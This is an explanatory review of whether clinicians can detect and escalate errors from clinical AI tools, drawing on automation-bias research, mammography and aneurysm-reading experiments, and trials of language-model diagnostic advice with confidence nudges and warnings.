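# Can frontline users detect and escalate AI errors? Human oversight in clinical AI deployment

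## What it means to oversee an AI tool at the point of care

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn of patients who are getting worse, suggest diagnoses, and write notes and letters. All of these tools sometimes produce AI errors, meaning outputs that are false, unsafe, misleading or missing something that matters for the patient, whether or not harm follows. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which is any arrangement that relies on people to notice, correct or stop a system's errors. Those people are mostly frontline users, the clinicians and other staff who see an output during care and act on it, edit it or file it. When a clinician reviews each output before it takes effect, this is called "clinician in the loop". In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health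 Organization all recommend this approach, and argues that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

A frontline user who can oversee an AI tool should be able to say how they would spot an error, what they would do next, and who would respond. A user may have a good answer to one of these questions but not to the others.

Users cannot spot an AI error when they have nothing to check the output against. An administrator who files an AI summary has not met the patient, and a nurse who reads a risk score usually cannot see how the model calculated it.

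Deciding how to respond to a suspected AI error is a separate difficulty from spotting it, as Toro-Tobon's opening example shows. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo a needless biopsy. If she overrides the tool, meaning she decides not to follow its output, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she is liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

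Suppose the clinician overrides the tool and is correct. Her patient is safe, but the tool will make the same mistake on the next similar nodule unless she escalates the problem by passing it to someone with more expertise or with authority over the tool. Escalation needs a responder, a named person or team who must act. A senior colleague can decide the patient's care but may have no authority over the software. Research offers little guidance on this step. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

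### The kinds of tool, and what an error looks like in each

Image readers attach a label, a mark or a score to a scan or photograph. The typical error is a wrong label, such as a cyst flagged as cancer or a cancer passed as normal. Users have a better chance of catching errors with these tools than with any others, because they can look at the same image. Image readers can also fail in ways that staff notice but cannot fix on the spot. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), describes a Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. The system rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, although human readers could read them. Staff repeatedly retook the photographs, waiting times grew, and patients went to specialists they did not need to see.

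Risk alert models use a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and send an alert when the estimate is high enough. Staff can see false alarms and grow tired of them, but a missed alert is harder to notice because the screen looks the same as when no alert is needed. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains how a model can miss cases in a way that a ward nurse has no way of knowing about. If most of the sepsis cases in its training data came from intensive care, the model may treat being in intensive care as a sign of sepsis and underestimate the risk on general wards, even in patients with clear symptoms. The CIEHF paper adds that an independent test of one widely used sepsis model found it markedly less accurate than the internal tests had suggested, with enough false alerts to make staff pay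 less attention to them.

Diagnostic chatbots, which answer questions about a case in prose, run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text to write answers, summaries and drafts. Developers optimise these models to predict the next likely word. That procedure doesn't check facts, so an invented finding or reference can appear in the same assured tone as a true one. AHRQ also cites tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended different diagnostic and treatment steps when only the patient's race or sex changed. A clinician who sees one recommendation for one patient can't detect this fault, however carefully they read it, because the recommendation may be plausible and the fault shows only when somebody compares many.

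Drafting tools write discharge summaries, replies to patients' messages and similar documents for a person to check and send. Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. Both can invent things, but an omission, such as a symptom the patient mentioned and the note leaves out, is harder to find. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on scribes, warns that clinicians must detect omissions and shifts of emphasis that the text may not reveal. To catch these, the clinician has to remember the conversation. AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who relies on a scribe may therefore remember less of the consultation than one who typed the note. AHRQ also cites an evaluation in which scribes introduced errors into 70 percent of notes, though that figure does not separate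 harmless errors from dangerous ones.

How a hospital fits a tool into its work matters as much as the type of tool. Strong and colleagues distinguish AI that assists or acts as a second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that proposes an output for a person to verify. In the last arrangement, a person sees every output. When AI sorts the queue, a case it wrongly ranks as low priority may wait a long time before anyone looks at it, however carefully the user reviews the cases at the top.

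### Accepting and rejecting an output

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, where the user acts on a wrong output, such as a doctor ordering a biopsy because of a false flag. It also produces errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the AI did not prompt it, such as a nurse not checking on a feverish patient because no alert has come. Information missing from an AI scribe's draft is not an error of omission in this sense, because the fault is in the output rather than in the user's response. AHRQ says that automation bias is a particular danger under time pressure and heavy workload. It also notes that hospitals often buy AI to lighten the workload, and that clinicians may get this benefit by checking less.

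An output is sound or faulty, and the user accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible results.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound output** | Correct use | False rejection |
| **Faulty output** | Missed error | Caught error |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the user notices. If the user rejects every faulty output she notices, this rate is the number of caught errors divided by all the faulty outputs in the bottom row. The false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs, in the top row, that the user stops or overrides. Both rates are necessary, because a user could reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything.

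A hypothetical example shows how the rate of catching faulty outputs and the rate of rejecting sound ones interact. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. A user who accepts them all makes the right decision 980 times (98 percent) but provides no oversight. A careful colleague catches 15 of the 20 faults and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 sound outputs (5 percent). She makes the right decision 946 times (94.6 percent), so her overall accuracy is lower than that of the user who never checks. Because 49 of her 64 objections were mistaken, she may also lose standing on the ward and learn to object less. Whether the 15 catches justify the 49 false rejections depends on the stakes. Briefly delaying a routine letter is worthwhile if it helps stop an unsafe dose, but withholding a treatment the patient needed may be as bad as the error the check was meant to prevent.

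The table records what users do, but users can override an error without realising that the tool is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave doctors and final-year medical students a heart-sound classifier that grew steadily less reliable. The participants overrode some of the faulty outputs, but most did not notice that the tool was failing, and professional experience made no difference to the results. A user who overrides a wrong output without noticing the wider failure protects one patient but has no reason to escalate, so even an able responder never hears about it.

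### Ironies of automation

Engineers and psychologists encountered these problems long before hospitals had AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where designers had automated the control of a process. The human operator was left to monitor the automatic system and, if it went wrong, to call someone more experienced or take over. Bainbridge thought each of these tasks was harder than it looked. Hospitals ask something similar of nurses who receive risk alerts.

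Monitoring is subject to the vigilance decrement, the decline over time in how well a person detects rare events. Drawing on laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clinician could easily sign an AI-drafted note in the same way, without noticing what it says.

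Taking over when the machine fails is also hard, partly because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be out of practice by the time it fails, and the failure will probably require more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing, which is why manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Calling the supervisor may not help, because the supervisor may be out of practice too. Bainbridge also suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

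Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. The operator can judge only whether the system's decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is hard to say what that judgement would be based on. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which is too strong for many clinical tools. The doctor can examine the patient, ask about a symptom or order another test, and so has evidence the model never had. But the objection holds wherever the user sees only what the tool saw, and it is strongest where the hospital bought the tool because it reads that material better than the staff do.

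Most clinicians see AI outputs one at a time, among other tasks, and few monitor a display for hours. The more relevant source is therefore Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had until then mostly studied automation bias separately from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Clinicians on most wards work this way most of the time. Missing an AI error then looks less like carelessness, because busy people attend to whatever seems to need it, and a tool that has been right for weeks seems to need little attention.

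If so, improving the tool can weaken the check on it. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant as a model's errors become rarer. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, a user who detects 80 percent of the faults misses four. If the tool's error rate halves but the user's detection rate falls to 40 percent, the user misses six. These figures are also invented, and detection is unlikely to fall so neatly, but they show why a hospital cannot assume that fewer errors will reach its patients when a tool becomes more accurate.

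### Oversight without exceptional vigilance

In a *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) applied this line of thought to clinical AI. They argued that health systems cannot reliably depend on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe, because people err. They recommended design strategies that make human vigilance more effective, rather than the usual response of asking for more of it.

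Such design might follow Bainbridge, who wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to see, and wanted alarms for any rare event that a person must notice quickly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that tools show how uncertain an output is, and that hospitals and developers watch for shifts across many patients, which no single doctor is in a position to see. In their experiment, making doctors commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. Explanations helped in many of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, but in some they added to users' mental load or led them to rely on the AI too much.

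*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, defines two useful terms. A "vigilance dependency" is a function that works only while people pay persistently close attention, such as a rule that a clinician must cross-check every area an AI system highlights on a chest X-ray. The same system could instead serve as a "vigilance augmentation", running in the background and looking for errors in the clinician's own reading.

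Some doctors and researchers now doubt that a human should oversee the AI at all. According to a *JAMA* essay of August 2026, as reported by the trade magazine Medical Economics, where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, people who step in to correct it will probably make the results worse. In terms of the table, their false rejections outnumber or outweigh their catches. Schlicker and colleagues' results partly support this. While the tool was at its most reliable, doctors using it did worse than the tool would have done alone. Once it began to fail, they did better than the tool, though worse than doctors with no tool. The argument for removing the human therefore depends on the tool continuing to work, but oversight is meant for the times when it fails. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or at least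 do no worse than the person alone. A hospital could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so it should specify which one it is using.

If people do stay in the loop, their checks have to work without exceptional vigilance, because the user may be a new doctor, an agency nurse, or someone at the end of a long night with patients waiting. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), says that assistive AI risks putting "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar worry from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, that rushed care, most common where money is short, leaves little room for careful checking. He recommends that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, supported by training and continued monitoring, and eventually assess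 AI tools on whether they can work safely without constant supervision.

A family doctor finishes an evening clinic with a dozen notes to sign, all drafted by an AI scribe, and one leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned in passing. Even if she has been told to read more carefully, she may miss the omission because the note reads well and she has seen eleven other people since. She is more likely to catch it if she signs each note before seeing the next patient, or if the software shows the draft beside the allergies mentioned in the recording. She also needs a quick way to report the omission and someone at the practice responsible for raising it with the supplier.

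## Wrong suggestions on mammograms: an experiment with radiologists

Radiologists can check an AI tool's reading of a breast X-ray against the image itself, and they have years of training in doing so. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well they do this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Earlier studies had suggested that older computer-aided detection software could make radiologists less accurate, but according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), nobody had examined how AI-based systems affect mammogram reading.

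Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The category tells other doctors how worrying the image is and what to do next. Category 1 means that nothing is abnormal and category 2 that a finding is benign. Category 3 means probably benign, and usually leads to an early repeat scan. Category 4 is suspicious and category 5 very likely cancer, and both usually lead to a biopsy. (Category 0 is for incomplete examinations and 6 for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.)

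The researchers controlled the category suggested for every mammogram and made the suggestions appear to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
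| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

For the 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category two or three times on average, and very experienced radiologists did so five or six times. They may have detected somewhat more of the errors than this, since a radiologist could recognize that a suggestion was wrong but still choose another wrong category.

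Experience did help. Subtracting the table's figures for right suggestions from 100 shows that the inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20 percent of right suggestions and the very experienced about 18 percent. The very experienced therefore corrected errors more than twice as often without rejecting more good advice, which suggests that they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. They were also less swayed by false alarms. On the researchers' measure of how far a suggestion that was too high pulled readers' ratings upwards, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. But the very experienced group had only five radiologists, and even they, with an average of more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

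A wrong category may only move a patient from routine screening to an early repeat scan, so it is not the same as a missed cancer. The main comparison is between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, rather than between reading with and without AI, so part of the gap could arise because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify.

### Does it happen with real tools?

The 2023 result is open to doubt because the researchers invented the mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product. Ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without Lunit. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit marking suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit missed and 14 cases without cancer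 that it wrongly marked.

On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 comparison because the same people had read the same images unaided. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cases, 0.44 a second with AI against 0.47 without. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced search. The change is small, so it probably explains only part of the drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

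False marks had the opposite effect. On the cancer-free cases that Lunit wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram for which six of the ten readers would have recalled the patient when working alone. Lunit marked three regions on it, with suspicion scores of 10, 35 and 35 out of 100, and only two readers then recalled the patient. The low scores may have reassured the readers. However, they always read the cases alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the cases again.

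A German experiment on brain scans helps separate the effect of experience from that of the type of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without mdbrain, a commercial tool that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Half the scans carried at least one false mark. Without the tool, the three least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly clear. When they could see the marks, they rated only seven as certainly clear and recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both with and without the tool.

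Although mdbrain misled the trainees, it also raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69 percent to 100 percent. If a hospital removed the tool to spare patients needless scans, its newest readers would miss more aneurysms. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) go further in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* and argue that ignoring good advice does more damage than following bad advice.

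The effect holds with real tools, but it depends more on the kind of error than the 2023 figures suggested. An expert can examine and dismiss a false mark, but a missed cancer leaves no mark to check, and long experience did not protect Taib and colleagues' readers from that kind of error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The researchers had not set out to test such misses, so it is unknown whether that trust would have led these readers to miss a diagnosis.

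The way AI helps radiologists may be part of the problem. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* describes how a Dutch team tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The team's paper, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), reports that AI support made the radiologists more accurate, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is an efficient way to search, but radiologists could miss a cancer outside the suspicious areas.

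The pattern extends beyond radiology. For *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 decisions about whether the skin around photographed wounds showed maceration (softening by moisture). The AI's advice influenced accuracy more than any characteristic of the participants did. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level, while correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. A tenfold rise in probability would require unaided accuracy of 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds. In an earlier experiment with wound images, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking et al. told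 participants that they would receive recommendations, but not that these could be wrong. A hospital that introduces a tool without telling staff that it can be wrong should probably expect similar deference.

### When the patient is in the room

In these experiments, the readers worked from stored images, and their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that was closer to ordinary work. At a Copenhagen hospital, 20 medical students and doctors each scanned the same five volunteer patients, one of whom had thyroid cancer. They assessed each nodule themselves, ran a commercial tool called S-Detect on an image they had chosen, and then assessed the nodule again. The researchers used each assessment to determine whether the patient should have a biopsy, and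 compared the result with the view of three experts.

The tool made little difference overall. Biopsy decisions were right 69.8 percent of the time before the AI and 69.3 percent after it. Participants changed only 11 of the 90 decisions that the researchers could analyse, four for the better and seven for the worse. Students made seven of the changes and the most experienced group made one. So few changes cannot show that S-Detect does harm, but their rarity suggests that people who have examined the patient and written down an opinion don't abandon it easily, although the trial had no group that saw the AI's answer first for comparison.

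More important for oversight, S-Detect's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who held the probe, even though the patients and machines were the same. It recognised the one cancer in only 15 percent of scans. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, explains that a tool given a poor view can return a confident wrong answer. An operator who captures a poor view has therefore helped cause the error she is supposed to detect. She might expose the error by freezing a second image and running the tool again, because a diagnosis that changes with the angle of the probe deserves little trust.

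Clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, and RSNA reports that Dratsch suggests users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. But some radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study described pressure to go along with the AI. Two said the legal risk would compel them to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. This kind of accountability encourages radiologists to act on false alarms but doesn't similarly encourage them to look for what the software missed.

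The best evidence from real patients comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Automation bias evidently did not cancel the benefit of AI in this trial. But radiologists using AI may still have missed some cancers they would have found alone, and the trial's totals cannot reveal whether they did. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

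### Errors that hardly ever happen

In the later part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A clinic would probably soon stop using a tool with that error rate, so the experiment doesn't show how well radiologists would catch errors from a more accurate one.

There are reasons to think they would do worse. AHRQ warns that vigilance may fall as errors become rarer. People also miss a larger share of the things they search for as those things become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe describes this effect in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) and puts the prevalence of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4 percent. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, computer marks reduce this problem when they are accurate, but lead people to miss more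 cancers when they are not.

There are also reasons to think they would do better. Real tools tend to repeat their mistakes. Five of the ten false marks that Kim and colleagues classified were loops in a blood vessel, and a radiologist who uses the product every day could learn to expect them. The errors in the 2023 experiment were invented, so readers had little chance to learn which mistakes to expect. Fewer false marks would also leave more time for each image. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more.

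With practice, radiologists may therefore get better at dismissing false marks than at finding missed cancers. Suppose that a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, that 20 of them show cancer, and that her tool finds 80 percent of the cancers and wrongly marks 5 percent of the healthy women. (The prevalence is from Wolfe, and the other numbers are invented.) The tool will make about 250 false marks and miss four cancers. She will get constant practice in dismissing false marks but very little in finding what the tool overlooked, and she may not learn of the missed cancers until the patients fall ill. This cannot explain Taib and colleagues' results, because their readers had little experience of AI, but it suggests that routine use could widen the gap they found.

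None of the experiments described here varied how often the AI was wrong, so the question remains open, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cautions that a test set with extra cancers may make readers more vigilant and more likely to correct errors than in ordinary screening. If so, radiologists at work would catch fewer of the AI's misses than these experiments indicate. Long use of AI may also erode the skill that gave experienced radiologists their advantage. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

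### Showing the AI's reasons

The pretend system of 2023 came with a heatmap of the parts of the breast behind its supposed evaluation, but the radiologists were still misled. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* the same year, was an early and much-cited test of whether explanations help users catch AI errors. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

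Later results on images are more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated cases to mislead radiologists, then added heatmaps. With heatmaps, the share of biased decisions among junior readers fell from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. Senior readers still made a biased decision in about one manipulated case in six. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have misread the heatmaps or made quick judgements under time pressure, which would be a concern for any busy department.

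A heatmap helps because a radiologist can compare the coloured area with what she sees there. A written explanation is harder to check unless the reader already knows the subject. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations from a large language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing rationale accompanied bad advice, and resistance to bad advice grew with clinical experience. So written explanations are riskiest for new staff, and probably for administrators with no clinical training.

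Explanations also do little to help readers catch a cancer that the tool has missed, which is the error that misled the most experienced mammogram readers. The tool usually has no finding to explain in these cases, and a heatmap with nothing highlighted may only reassure the reader further. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser proposes a check that doesn't depend on the person reading the scan. She wants each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, because even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

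## Wrong diagnostic advice from a language model: two trials with trained physicians

A radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look at the scan again, but a chatbot gives its diagnosis in fluent prose, and Sánchez argues that checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis alone. Teaching doctors how language models go wrong is an obvious remedy. A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, has run two trials with doctors who had already received this training.

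The preprint on the first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors registered in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. The doctors could consult or ignore a recommendation generated by ChatGPT-4o for each case, and could also use their ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. The other 22 received a set in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

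Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. They assessed the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
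| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate the harm because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of those cases, compared with about 90 percent for doctors with sound advice. Some doctors may also have avoided the errors by never reading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The scores don't measure how often doctors detected errors, because a doctor who read the wrong advice and rejected it could earn the same mark as one who ignored the chatbot.

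The preprint's confidence intervals, which show the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, look too narrow. The interval for the reasoning score is about as wide as it would be if all 264 answers were independent. But each doctor gave six answers, and a doctor who trusts the chatbot on one case will probably trust it on the next. The trial was also too small to show reliably which doctors were most at risk. Scores varied more in the group with faulty advice, but that would be expected when the advice was wrong in half of the cases.

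Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. It does show that these doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of teaching, which included how to criticise AI output. Part of the reason may be that the problem isn't specific to AI, and a course on language models might not change how doctors take advice in general. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent.

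### A traffic light for each answer

In their second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They again planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three vignettes, but this time both groups received the errors. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other saw them with a two-part "nudge".

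The first part was a baseline, ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was the same for every case and was meant to give doctors a realistic expectation of the tool. The second part was a rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Doctors could use this rating to decide which answers needed a closer look.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. This doesn't show that the nudge recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the second trial used a different model and different participants, and had no group with error-free advice. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the improvement may have come from doctors making better use of sound advice rather than detecting errors.

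Every doctor in the nudge group received both parts, so the trial cannot show which of them worked. The traffic light seems the better candidate, because a doctor who knows that a chatbot is right, say, 90 percent of the time still has to find the one answer in ten that is wrong.

### Where would the traffic light come from?

The Lahore group set the lights by averaging ratings from three language models, without using its knowledge of where the planted errors were. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. A hospital using a chatbot doesn't know where the errors are, but it could do the same by sending every recommendation to several models and showing the doctor the average.

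The reliability of such a light is much less certain. In the trial, the raters checked for errors that people had inserted. In a clinic, the errors would come from a language model, and other models may share them because they learned from much of the same text. GPT-5.1 would also be rating its own mistakes. The light could therefore be green for the errors that most need a doctor's attention. The raters would also see only what the doctor had typed, whereas a vignette contains the facts needed for the diagnosis. If she forgot to mention a drug the patient was taking, all three raters might approve an answer that was unsafe for that patient.

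The simpler check of asking the chatbot how sure it is may be unreliable. *ChatGPT in clinical decision support*, by the software company Tandem Health, describes an April 2026 evaluation of four language models on complex rheumatology cases. It found that the models' stated confidence was only weakly linked to the quality of their reasoning.

Many clinical chatbots already provide citations, which work like a confidence signal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of citations using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and writes an answer with linked sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own.

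CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians rating a question judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, and in only 8 of 23 if a source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small and the supportive citations weren't randomly assigned, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. A traffic light could still fail in the same way if doctors came to check green answers less.

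The light would therefore need the same regular local testing that the radiologist Paola Clauser proposes for mammogram software, and a new test whenever a supplier changed any of the models behind it.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning costs less than a traffic light, and a hospital can introduce one without new software. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, so its results provide little direct evidence about clinicians. The students imagined that they were clinicians and decided whether each tissue sample showed an invented disease, based on whether it had more dark or light cells. An AI system advised them on 60 samples and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. They then classified 25 more samples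 without it.

Before starting, some students were told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, others that it was right 80 percent of the time, and a third group was told nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures are equivalent, students told the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those told the accuracy rate. The baseline figure in the Lahore nudge reported accuracy, so a hospital might do better to display the error rate instead.

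In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped. In the third, people who did the task without AI made fewer errors than people who had the AI and the warning. The warning had reduced the harm but not removed it, even though people could see the answer by comparing two colours. A subtle error in a diagnosis would be harder to catch.

Vicente and Matute also found that participants could carry the AI's bias into the samples they classified alone, and that the warnings made this less likely. This matters for oversight over months of use, because a doctor who has absorbed a tool's repeated mistake will agree with the tool when the mistake recurs, and so will have no disagreement to investigate or report.

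The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they held more favourable views of AI. In a busy clinic, a doctor may not have time to check an answer even when a warning reminds her to.

### When the doctor rejects good advice

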